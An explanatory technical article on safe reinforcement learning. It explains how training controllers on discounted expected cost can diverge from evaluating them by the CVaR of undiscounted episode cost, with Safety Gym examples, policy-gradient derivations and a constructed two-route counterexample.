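# When training objectives and evaluated objectives diverge in learned control: discounted cost versus CVaR

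## What is a learned controller trained on, and what is it judged by?

A learned controller is a program that has learned to steer a machine by trial and error. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its parameters to raise that score. This adjustment requires a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters for the fastest improvement, so the training algorithm works on a quantity whose gradient it can estimate efficiently. People who judge whether the finished controller is safe often use a different quantity, computed from complete runs, and training that improves one can make the other worse. In the main case considered here, the controller trains on its average cost, with later costs counting for less, and its examiners look at the average cost of its worst runs.

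### A robot among hazards

Much of the research takes place in simulators, and one small task recurs often. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced it as part of Safety Gym, a suite of simulated environments from OpenAI. A simple robot called Point moves on a flat floor, with one actuator to turn it and another to drive it forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal, which is a marked circle on the floor. Each time it arrives, the goal moves somewhere else. Other circles are hazards, which the robot can drive across but should avoid.

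Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the original suite in *Safety-Gymnasium*, and *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the goal task, with eight hazards at random positions.

The state s_t describes where the robot, the goal and the hazards are at step t, and how the robot is moving. The action a_t is what the robot does next, here two numbers between −1 and 1, one for each actuator. The policy π is the rule that picks actions from what the robot observes, and in practice it is a neural network. An episode is one complete run, which lasts 1,000 steps in Safety Gym. The simulator shuffles the layout before each new episode, so the robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

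At every step, the simulator returns a reward r_t and a separate cost c_t. The reward is positive when the robot moves towards the goal, with a bonus for arriving. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. The designer also sets a budget d, the maximum acceptable cost over an episode. Ray and colleagues use d = 25, or one unsafe step in forty.

A designer could instead add the cost to the reward as a penalty. Ray and colleagues argue against this because nobody can tell before training how large a penalty will produce a given level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to cut through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. With a budget, the designer specifies the requirement and the algorithm finds the penalty.

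### Adding up the cost

The episodic cost C is the plain sum of the costs in one episode:

C = c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(T−1), where T is the number of steps.

The episodic cost C varies from run to run because the layout changes and the policy or the physics may involve chance. A policy therefore has a distribution of episodic costs, and its mean is the expected cost, J_C(π) = E[C].

Discounted cost is the same sum with a weight on each term:

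c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + … , so that the cost at step t counts γ^t.

The discount factor γ is below 1, which keeps the sum finite however long the task runs. Discounting also makes the sum easier to predict, because costs far in the future count for little. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, meaning that the discounted sum carries as much total weight as a plain sum over 100 steps. The weights shrink gradually. About 63 per cent of the total falls before step 100, a cost at step 100 still has a weight of 0.37, and a cost at step 500 has a weight below 0.01.

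Training algorithms compute discounted cost from every state the robot visits, not only the first, so they do not entirely miss a hazard late in the episode. But each prediction mainly reflects the next hundred or so steps of a thousand-step run. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, which measures the worst episodes of trained controllers, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report that the implementations they tested train their predictive functions on discounted targets but are evaluated on undiscounted totals. Their own controller uses γ = 0.99.

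Even the formal statements of the problem differ on which sum the budget applies to. Ray and colleagues apply it to the undiscounted episodic cost, while Ji and colleagues, defining the problem for the successor benchmark, apply it to the discounted cost over an infinite horizon. A robot that spends 2.5 per cent of its steps in hazards, spread evenly through the episode, has an expected episodic cost of 25, right at the budget, but a discounted cost of only about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. If someone applied the budget of 25 to the discounted sum by mistake, the robot could spend a quarter of its time in hazards and still comply.

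### The worst episodes

An expectation weights each outcome only by its likelihood, so a policy with an excellent average may still do something catastrophic on some runs (Godbout and Durand, 2025, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*). Two statistics from finance describe the bad end of the distribution.

Value at risk, VaR_α(C), is the cost threshold at which the worst fraction α of episodes begins. Precisely, it is the smallest number η for which the probability of C ≤ η is at least 1−α. Conditional value at risk, CVaR_α(C), is the average cost of that worst fraction, such as the worst tenth of episodes when α = 0.1. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the cost of the worst possible episode.

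Both definitions involve sorting episodes and picking out a tail, which is awkward to optimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round the sorting. They were working on investment portfolios, with financial loss where this robot has cost, and they proved that

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over η of { η + E[(C − η)^+]/α },

where (x)^+ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

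In the formula, η can be read as a guess at the threshold. If the guess rises slightly, the first term grows by the same amount. The second term shrinks by that amount times P(C > η)/α, because every episode with a cost above η now exceeds it by a little less. The two effects cancel when P(C > η) = α, which happens exactly when η is the value at risk (VaR). At that point the expression equals the threshold plus the average excess over it among the worst episodes, which is the tail average. The expression is convex in η, so any local minimum is global, and minimizing it over η gives CVaR without computing VaR first. With a sample of q episodes, the sample average replaces the expectation.

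Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that runs for 100 episodes, of which 90 cost 0 and 10 cost 100. The mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25. The worst tenth consists of the 10 episodes that cost 100, so CVaR_0.1 is 100, four times the budget.

With the same numbers, the minimum of the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is 100, as it should be. For any η between 0 and 100, only the ten bad episodes exceed η, each by 100 − η, so the expectation is 0.1 × (100 − η). Dividing by α = 0.1 leaves 100 − η, and adding η gives 100. The expression rises on either side of this range.

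VaR_0.1 is 0, because 90 per cent of episodes cost no more than that. It would still be 0 if the ten bad episodes had cost 1,000 each. The textbook shortcut of computing CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above VaR gives the wrong answer here. Every episode costs at least 0, so the shortcut returns the overall mean, 10. It works only for distributions without jumps, which is what Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed in 1999. They extended the theorem to general loss distributions in 2002, and Howlett and Piantadosi gave a direct proof in *A note on conditional value at risk (CVaR)* (2007). Safety evaluations need the general version because counts of unsafe steps are whole numbers and many episodes tie at zero.

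Tetteh and Fleming run each trained policy for 100 fresh episodes and average the ten costliest to estimate CVaR_0.1. They call a policy tail-safe when this estimate is within the budget d. Tail safety is stricter than having a mean within budget, but individual episodes can still exceed d. For example, if nine of the ten worst episodes cost 20 and the last costs 60, their average is 24, so the policy passes if d is 24.

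All of this concerns static CVaR, which is the CVaR of an episode's total cost, evaluated at the start of the episode. Nested CVaR instead applies the measure again at every step to the risk of the steps that follow, and the two generally give different values.

### What the multiplier responds to

The standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning, the constrained Markov decision process, does not mention the tail. Writing J_R(π) for the expected return, the mean total reward of an episode, it reads

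maximise J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Gradient methods do not handle a hard constraint directly, so many algorithms use the Lagrangian form:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is the weight on cost. The algorithm alternates between changing the policy to increase return minus λ times cost and changing λ in proportion to J_C(π) − d, the mean cost minus the budget. The multiplier therefore rises when the mean cost is over budget and falls when it is under, but never below zero.

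A policy that incurs a cost of exactly 10 in every episode has the same J_C as the policy from the worked example, which has ninety clean episodes and ten at 100. For both, J_C − d = 10 − 25 = −15, so λ falls by the same amount. The algorithm therefore lowers the penalty on cost for the second policy even though one episode in ten runs at four times the budget. The policy update doesn't single out the worst episodes either, because removing ten unsafe steps from one terrible episode reduces J_C by exactly as much as removing one unsafe step from each of ten mild ones.

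Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can account for at most the whole of the mean, so CVaR_0.1 can be at most ten times J_C. Keeping the mean within 25 therefore gives only a weak guarantee, that CVaR_0.1 is at most 250. To guarantee a CVaR_0.1 of at most 25 from the mean alone, a designer would have to hold the mean to 2.5, which would rule out many harmless policies, including one that costs 10 in every episode. Tetteh and Fleming note that when the policy is a neural network, the Lagrangian procedure does not guarantee even that the mean will end up within budget.

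### Surrogate, evaluated objective, intended goal

It helps to distinguish the surrogate, the evaluated objective and the intended goal. The surrogate is the differentiable quantity that the training algorithm improves. For the robot, it is discounted expected cost, weighted by λ against reward. The algorithm usually estimates this cost with a critic, a second neural network that learns to predict future cost from a state and an action. The evaluated objective is what the examiners compute from complete episodes after training, here CVaR_0.1 of the undiscounted episodic cost. The intended goal is what people wanted, presumably a robot that does not hurt anyone or break anything.

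Each of these is a proxy for the next, meaning a measure that stands in for it. The gap between the evaluated objective and the intended goal is large. Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to a step that clips the edge of a hazard and the same cost to a step through the middle, although the two are unlikely to be equally harmful in a real room. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that a controller can satisfy a badly designed cost function and still be unsafe, so that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want elsewhere. They answer that methods for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions. That seems right, but a cost function learned this way is itself another proxy.

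The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick whichever measure of money had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In a retrospective reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart allows that the oil shock and other upheavals would have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He presented a paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to the law. It said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...", where the pressure is "for control purposes". He recalls that he meant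 this as a humorous throwaway line and had only limited observation behind it.

The best-known version is shorter: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities, and Parker, Parsons and Azevedo quote her sentence in their glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*. McIntyre (2000) records that Strathern was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin.

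Goodhart was describing people, who change their behaviour when they are given a target. A robot's training algorithm has no such motive, but it does optimise a measure, so Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to it in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the reward function as a proxy for the true objective, which it may track across some range of policies and then diverge from as optimisation continues. They focus mostly on rewards that fail to capture what people want.

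The discussion below mainly concerns the other gap, between the surrogate objective and the evaluated one. This gap is narrower, and it can be detected without settling what people really want. Discounted cost and CVaR_0.1 are both functions of the same recorded zeros and ones, so anyone with the episode logs can compute both and check whether they moved in the same direction.

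## What does a policy-gradient update optimise?

During training, an algorithm has complete episodes, so in principle it could optimise CVaR_0.1 directly. Most algorithms optimise a surrogate instead, because safety costs are hard to differentiate, estimates from whole episodes are noisy, and critics learn better with discounting. Implementations then alter the surrogate's gradient, and one common alteration makes the update follow a direction that is not the gradient of any function.

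### Why algorithms use a surrogate

In the goal task, a slight shift in the robot's position usually leaves the cost unchanged, but at the edge of a hazard the cost jumps. The derivative of the cost is therefore zero or undefined, so differentiating through the simulator gives no useful direction. The same problem arises outside robotics. *Sequential Design of Genetic Circuits Under Uncertainty With Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the gradient another way because its simulator may be random and non-differentiable.

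The other method relies on randomness in the policy. If a policy outputs action probabilities, its expected cost varies smoothly with those probabilities, even if the cost itself jumps. The method works for any number computed from a whole episode, so jumps in the cost do not by themselves rule out training on CVaR, but the gradient estimates are noisy.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured the noise in these gradient estimates. Standard implementations estimate each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. For a simulated humanoid, the researchers compared these estimates with a nearly exact gradient computed from ten million pairs. The estimates correlated poorly with it, sometimes not at all or negatively, and the correlation got worse as training went on, although the controllers kept improving. In the goal task, 2,000 steps is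 only two episodes, so about four in five batches contain no episode from the worst tenth.

A critic reduces the noise by letting the algorithm use a learned prediction of future cost instead of the costs that happened to follow. But critics are easier to train with a discount factor below 1. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and scored them on undiscounted reward. They varied only the critic's discount factor, from 0.95 to 1. The best value was always below 1, and a value of 1 usually hurt performance.

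Variance is part of the reason, since an undiscounted total includes the randomness of every later step. Zhang and colleagues suspected another cause as well, so they gave the critic extra sampled transitions from each state, which should make its targets less noisy. At γ = 1 this made performance much worse in four of six tasks. They then tried critics that predict the undiscounted sum of rewards over the next H steps, which changes the horizon without shrinking the noise by a discount factor. An intermediate H usually did best. Their explanation is that a network has more trouble learning good internal features for long-range predictions, regardless of noise.

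### The gradient of discounted cost

Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy, and let J_γ(θ) be the expected discounted cost, E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …]. The probability of an episode is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum depend on θ, so

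∇J_γ(θ) = E[ (Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)) × (Σ_k γ^k c_k) ].

Neither the cost nor the simulator needs a derivative here. An action cannot affect costs that came before it, and the terms that pair an action with earlier costs average to zero. For the action at step t, this leaves the costs from t onwards, which equal γ^t times the discounted cost counted afresh from step t. Write Q_γ(s_t, a_t) for the expected value of that fresh count, which is the quantity a critic learns to predict. Then

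∇J_γ(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Q_γ(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ].

To reduce cost, the algorithm steps against this gradient, which makes costly actions less likely. Most implementations first subtract V_γ(s_t), the average of Q_γ over the policy's actions in that state, from Q_γ. Using this difference, called the advantage, reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

The discount factor appears twice in the policy gradient. Inside Q_γ, it discounts future costs relative to step t. The outer γ^t discounts step t itself relative to the start of the episode. At γ = 0.99, the outer factor would give the second half of a 1,000-step episode almost no weight in the update. Programmers usually leave it out. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2020) found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library, omit the outer factor, and that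 only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions the omission.

The altered update, for an algorithm that always uses fresh episodes, is

F(θ) = E[ Σ_t Q_γ(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ].

### A direction that belongs to no objective

F is not the gradient of discounted cost, and Nota and Thomas proved that in general it is not the gradient of any other function either. Their proof uses the fact that differentiating a smooth function first by θ_1 and then by θ_2 gives the same result as the reverse order. So if F is a gradient with components F_1 and F_2, then ∂F_1/∂θ_2 must equal ∂F_2/∂θ_1.

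Their counterexample has two states and is stated in rewards. An episode starts in s_1, where action a_1 leads to s_2 and action a_2 ends the episode. In s_2, a_1 earns a reward of 1 and a_2 earns nothing, and the episode ends either way. The policy chooses a_1 with probability σ(θ_1) in the first state and σ(θ_2) in the second, where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Working out the altered update gives

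F_1 = γσ′(θ_1)σ(θ_2) and F_2 = σ(θ_1)σ′(θ_2).

Differentiating F_1 by θ_2 gives γσ′(θ_1)σ′(θ_2), while differentiating F_2 by θ_1 gives the same expression without the γ. When γ is below 1, the two differ at every parameter value, so no function has F as its gradient, even in a small region. The mismatch arises because F_1 is the derivative of the expected discounted reward, γσ(θ_1)σ(θ_2), with respect to θ_1, while F_2 is the derivative of the expected undiscounted reward, σ(θ_1)σ(θ_2), with respect to θ_2. The same argument holds if the reward of 1 is a cost instead.

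An update without an objective can still reach a sensible policy, but Nota and Thomas's second example shows a case where it does not. The policy has a single parameter and chooses a_1 with the same probability p in every state. In the first state, a_1 earns 1 and a_2 earns −1. In the second, a_1 earns −2 and then 100, while a_2 earns 2 and then −100. With γ = 0, the action values include only the immediate reward. The first state then pushes p up with a strength of 2 and the second pushes it down with a strength of 4, so p falls towards zero. The total reward approaches −99, the worst possible, although always choosing a_1 would earn 99. The true discounted gradient at γ = 0 counts only the first state, so it would raise p.

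Nobody trains with γ = 0, but Nota and Thomas say similar examples exist for long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher. Sharing a parameter between states is also normal, since every neural network does it. In their October 2026 revision, they state that the theorem assumes fresh episodes and exact action values. It does not cover algorithms that reuse old experience, or surrogates fixed for one batch of data.

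### A biased step towards the undiscounted mean

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, offers a kinder reading of the same update. Few people want the discounted objective anyway, so he compares F with the gradient of the undiscounted total J. He starts from an identity:

J(θ) = Σ_s d_γ(s) V_γ(s).

Here d_γ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, plus 1−γ times the expected number of later visits to it. The identity holds because each cost gets a total weight of 1. A cost at step k has weight γ^k in the V_γ term for the starting state, and weight (1−γ)γ^(k−t) in the term for each later step t from 1 to k.

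Differentiating the product gives two sums. The first contains the derivatives of V_γ and is exactly F. The second contains the derivatives of d_γ, which describe how changing the policy affects the states it visits. F omits the second sum, whose terms all carry a factor of 1−γ, so the error is at most a constant times 1−γ. Nota also proves that if γ rises towards 1 fast enough as the learning rate shrinks, the method has the usual guarantees of gradient ascent on undiscounted reward.

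This suits the safety problem fairly well, because Ray and colleagues apply their budget to undiscounted cost. But controllers are usually trained at a fixed γ, and Nota's constant grows with the number of states and the length of the episode, so the bound may be very loose for a long task.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, derive a bound of the same order against a different reference, the true discounted gradient. They first rescale both updates so that each is an average over states. The true gradient weights a state by its discounted visits and the altered one by its plain visits. Suppose that from any state, under any policy, the episode ends within m steps with probability at least 1−ρ. Then the total difference between the two sets of weights is at most

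2m(1−γ)/(1−ρ),

and the difference between the gradients is also at most a constant times 1−γ. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a positive chance of starting in every non-terminal state, and bounded derivatives of the action probabilities. For tasks that never end, it assumes instead that every policy eventually mixes through all the states.

The bound is not much help for a robot at γ = 0.99. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, m is 1,000 and ρ can be arbitrarily close to zero, which gives a bound of 20. Two sets of weights that each add up to 1 can differ by at most 2, so the bound is informative only when γ exceeds 0.999.

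According to other results in the paper, the altered update still reaches the best policy when every state has its own parameters, sometimes faster than the true gradient. This is consistent with the bad example from Nota and Thomas, which depended on one parameter controlling the policy in several states. In three small tasks with neural networks, the two updates generally became more alike as γ approached 1.

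Zhang and colleagues tested the omission on harder problems. They put the outer factor back into PPO and compared the corrected version with the ordinary one on twelve combinations of simulated robot and discount factor. Even when they scored the robots on discounted reward, which the corrected version is supposed to optimise, ordinary PPO did better in eight of the twelve. They think that late steps help the network learn useful features. To check this, they used the surplus weight on late steps only to train the network's shared layers. This version improved on the corrected one in all eight cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five.

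They then reversed the sign of the reward once γ^t dropped below 0.05, which happens at step 59 when γ = 0.95. Late steps now trained the policy to do the opposite of what the early steps required, but hardly affected the discounted score. Ordinary PPO lost by a large margin in ten of the twelve tasks. So the omission helps when the late part of an episode resembles the early part. The two parts are probably similar in the goal task, since the robot keeps doing the same thing until time runs out. The omission would be riskier for a controller that first crosses open ground and then works close to people.

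### One update of a Lagrangian actor-critic

The outer discount factor is one of several substitutions. Suppose a robot learns with an algorithm in the style of TD3 or soft actor-critic (SAC), two common methods that learn from stored experience, with separate critics for reward and cost and a multiplier λ. At step 400, the robot is inside a hazard.

The program records the state, the action, the reward, the cost of 1 and the next state in a replay buffer, which also holds transitions from many earlier versions of the policy. It then draws a random batch from the buffer, so the update uses states that old policies visited in place of those the current policy would visit. The draw does not depend on the step number, so the outer γ^t disappears here as well.

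The program next updates the cost critic, whose target for this transition is the observed cost plus γ times its own prediction for the next state. If that prediction is 3, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, and the program adjusts the critic towards it. This step replaces the undiscounted cost of the rest of the episode with a discounted one. It also replaces the costs that actually followed with the critic's own estimate, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping makes the target less noisy, but an error in the prediction for one state passes into the targets for the states before it. These errors can be large. Ilyas and colleagues found that the critics of a simulated walker matched their training targets well but were still about 50 per cent off the true returns.

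The program then changes the policy to raise the predicted reward minus λ times the predicted cost, averaged over the batch. This kind of algorithm differentiates through the critics, which are neural networks and so are differentiable, unlike the simulator. It uses the slope of a learned prediction in place of the slope of the real future cost. Training fits the critic's values but does not ensure that its slopes are right. Nota and Thomas point out that, for TD3, calling this the gradient of the stated objective requires explaining how the states in the buffer relate to the weights in the theorem.

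Finally, the program updates the multiplier λ. If recent episodes had a mean cost of 31 against a budget of 25, a step size of 0.01 raises λ by 0.06. This is the first step to use the undiscounted episodic cost C, and it uses only the mean. λ rises with undiscounted cost but multiplies a discounted prediction. When costs are spread evenly through the episode, the two differ by a roughly constant factor, and λ can grow to compensate. However, λ cannot restore the weight that discounting removes from a cost that arrives several hundred steps after the action that caused it.

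### PPO's clipped surrogate

PPO avoids the replay buffer. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to collect a fresh batch with the current policy, take many gradient steps on that batch, and then throw it away. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that produced the data. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

r_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t),

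which is the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one. The basic surrogate is the average of r_t × A_t over the batch, where A_t is the estimated advantage. In a Lagrangian version, A_t is the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. As *Reparameterization Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) spells out, this scores the new policy on the old policy's states and advantages. At the old parameters its slope matches that of the original estimator, and the match weakens as the policy moves away.

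To discourage large moves, PPO maximises the average of

min( r_t A_t, clip(r_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t ),

where clip limits the ratio to the range from 1−ε to 1+ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an action had probability 0.5 and an advantage of 2. Raising its probability to 0.6 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the term to 2.4. Raising it further leaves the term at 2.4, so the gradient vanishes. If the probability falls instead, the minimum keeps the full loss. On seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

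Because the batch is fixed, this surrogate is a well-defined function with a gradient, and the theorem of Nota and Thomas does not apply to it. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, proved that this gradient differs from that of the true return by at most a constant times the distance between the new and old parameters. They assume bounded rewards and a policy whose log-probabilities have bounded, smoothly varying gradients. They keep the outer γ^t, note that PPO ignores it, and call the omission harmless. That claim is hard to reconcile with the reversed-reward experiment.

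*Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the surrogate as reliable only near the policy that collected the data. Clipping does not guarantee that the policy stays there. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, trained a one-legged hopping robot and found that the ratio regularly went outside its limits under standard PPO, which made ten passes over each batch. Once a large step moves the ratio outside the limits, the gradient is zero and does not bring it back. PPO with a single pass stayed within the limits but performed worse.

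Ilyas and colleagues compared the surrogate with the true return at several points in training. At each point, they moved the parameters along the update direction and along a random one, and plotted both quantities. The two surfaces roughly agreed early in training, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return. With far more data, the mismatch mostly disappeared for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that needs more computation and explicitly limits the size of each step. The mismatch remained for PPO, so noise alone cannot explain it.

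In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped undiscounted return around trained policies in 27 environments. They often found cliffs along the policy gradient, where return holds steady or rises for a short distance and then collapses. Updates from A2C, a simpler algorithm, often went over these cliffs, while PPO's mostly did not. PPO may therefore succeed partly because its updates cause smaller drops in return, even when their direction is poor.

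Wang, Zhang and Gao argue that in many robot tasks the discounted return is such a rough function of the policy parameters that its gradient may not exist. By their estimate, a small parameter change of size x can alter the return by about x^(−log γ/Λ), where Λ measures how quickly small disturbances to the robot's motion grow. When Λ exceeds −log γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, the exponent is below 1 and the function can be too rough to have a gradient. Raising γ makes this worse. The bounds on the dropped factor are therefore a reason to choose a γ close to 1, but this roughness and the difficulty of training critics are reasons to choose a lower one.

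The same researchers credit PPO's success mainly to its critic. When they gave the critic more training steps per batch, the plain policy gradient matched or beat PPO on standard benchmarks without clipping. Yet PPO's critic can predict the effect of an update poorly. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, applied 10,000 alternative updates to trained PPO policies on each of four robot tasks and compared the critic's values with the resulting returns. The correlation ranged from 0.20 for a two-legged walker to 0.74 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. HalfCheetah was also the only task in which ordinary PPO gave steadier returns after an update than any of the alternatives they tried.

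## How can falling discounted cost go with rising CVaR?

Training on discounted expected cost can make a controller's worst episodes worse, even with exact gradients and perfect critics, because this objective differs from CVaR_0.1 in two ways. It gives little weight to late costs, and it averages over all episodes instead of the costliest tenth. Either difference can reverse the ranking of two policies, so correcting only one may still produce the wrong policy.

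### Two routes past a hazard

In a constructed example, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the budget d is 25 and γ is 0.99. A hazard lies directly in front of the robot's starting position. Under policy A, the robot always drives straight through the hazard, so its first 20 steps are unsafe, and it stays clear of hazards afterwards. Under policy B, the robot takes a longer route around the hazard. In 90 per cent of episodes it incurs no cost. In the other 10 per cent, the detour leads into a cramped corner, where every step from 500 to 599 is unsafe.

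| Measure of cost | Policy A | Policy B | Policy with the lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted mean | 18.21 | 0.042 | B |
| Discounted CVaR_0.1 | 18.21 | 0.417 | B |
| Undiscounted mean | 20 | 10 | B |
| Undiscounted CVaR_0.1 | 20 | 100 | A |

For A, the first 20 discount weights add up to (1 − 0.99^20)/(1 − 0.99) = 18.21. Every episode is the same, so this is both the discounted mean and the discounted CVaR. For B, a bad episode has a discounted cost of 0.99^500 × (1 − 0.99^100)/(1 − 0.99) = 0.417. The bad episodes are exactly the worst tenth, so the discounted CVaR is also 0.417, and the discounted mean is a tenth of that.

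Policy A is tail-safe, while policy B's worst episodes have a cost of four times the budget. An algorithm that minimises discounted expected cost would still replace A with B. Its training curve would show discounted cost falling by 99.8 per cent, while CVaR, the evaluated objective, would rise fivefold.

Training algorithms also compute discounted cost from later states, so they can account for late hazards, but whether that helps depends on when the robot makes its choice. If it could still turn back at step 490, ten steps before the corner, the discounted cost of carrying on would be about 57, and the update would strongly discourage it. If the robot instead commits to a route with its first action, only the predicted cost of that action affects the choice, and a perfect critic predicts 18.21 for A and 0.042 for B. Dropping the outer factor γ^t from the policy gradient makes no difference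 here, because that factor is 1 at the first step. The effect of discounting is therefore worst when an action causes harm hundreds of steps later and the robot has no chance to correct it in between.

The trade-off between mean cost and CVaR also occurs in learned policies. In an experiment in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm learned a policy with a mean cost of 1.18 and a CVaR of 4.46. With a constraint on CVaR, the same kind of algorithm learned a policy with a higher mean cost, 2.00, but a lower CVaR, also 2.00.

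### Correcting one difference at a time

B's undiscounted CVaR is five times A's, but either averaging over all episodes or discounting is enough to reverse the ranking. Averaging divides B's figure by 10 and leaves A's unchanged, so B's becomes half of A's. Discounting alone divides the cost of B's bad episodes by 240 and A's cost by only 1.1, so B's figure becomes about 1/44 of A's.

If the training objective is discounted CVaR, A becomes the better policy when γ is raised above about 0.997, an effective horizon of roughly 335 steps. If the objective is the discounted mean, no value of γ makes A better, because B's mean cost is half of A's even without discounting. A's advantage in tail cost also depends on α. For α of 0.1 or more, B's undiscounted CVaR_α is 10/α, so A has the lower tail cost only when α is below 0.5.

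Some current methods use CVaR but still calculate it from discounted cost. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) train critics to predict the quantiles of discounted cost and compute CVaR from them. In their speed-control tasks, however, the cost limit applies to the total over a 1,000-step episode. At the first step of the constructed example, a perfect critic of this kind would give 18.21 for A and 0.417 for B. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* also uses discounted cost in its CVaR constraint. For chance constraints, which limit the probability of exceeding a cost threshold, it sets γ to 1 because future threats often matter as much as current ones. That reason seems to apply equally to CVaR when the cost measures safety.

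Another option is to remove the discount and keep the mean. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, train on many simulators at once, each running only a short segment between policy updates. They start the simulators at different points in the episode, so a batch covers all of it. They add up the average cost of each segment to estimate the cost of a full episode, and their method allows γ = 1.

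An algorithm can estimate mean episode cost from separate segments because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, which is not true of CVaR. For example, an episode might have ten segments, each with a one-in-ten chance of costing 10. If the same tenth of episodes incur the cost in all ten segments, those episodes cost 100 each and CVaR_0.1 is 100. If each episode incurs the cost in exactly one segment, every episode costs 10 and CVaR_0.1 is 10. The segment statistics are identical in both cases, so an algorithm needs totals for complete episodes to measure the tail.

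### From A to B by small steps

Gradient training changes a policy gradually, so it helps to define policies between A and B. Suppose the robot's first action sets how widely it swings round the first hazard, measured by a number x between 0 and 1. At x = 0 it follows A, and at x = 1 B. In between, each of the first 20 steps costs 1 − x, as it might if cost fell with distance from the hazard's centre. The late cost of 100 occurs with probability 0.1x².

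The undiscounted mean is then 20(1 − x) + 10x². For CVaR_0.1, the worst tenth of episodes includes all those that end up in the corner, and they make up a fraction x² of that tenth. Every episode also pays the early cost, so

CVaR_0.1 = 20(1 − x) + 100x².

Discounting turns the 20 into 18.21 and the 100 into 0.417.

| x | Discounted mean | Discounted CVaR_0.1 | Undiscounted mean | Undiscounted CVaR_0.1 |
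|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.21 | 18.21 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 16.39 | 16.39 | 18.1 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 14.57 | 14.58 | 16.4 | 20 |
| 0.345 | 11.93 | 11.98 | 14.3 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 9.12 | 9.21 | 12.5 | 35 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 100 |

Both discounted measures and the undiscounted mean fall all the way from A to B. The undiscounted CVaR falls to 19 at x = 0.1, returns to its starting value at x = 0.2, passes the budget near x = 0.345 and ends at 100. An engineer who checked the undiscounted CVaR early in training would see it improving along with the surrogate and would have no warning of the later rise.

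The early improvement comes from squaring x, which makes the corner very unlikely at first. If the probability were 0.1x instead, CVaR_0.1 would be 20 + 80x, which rises from the start. The general theory of such turning points does not depend on this curve.

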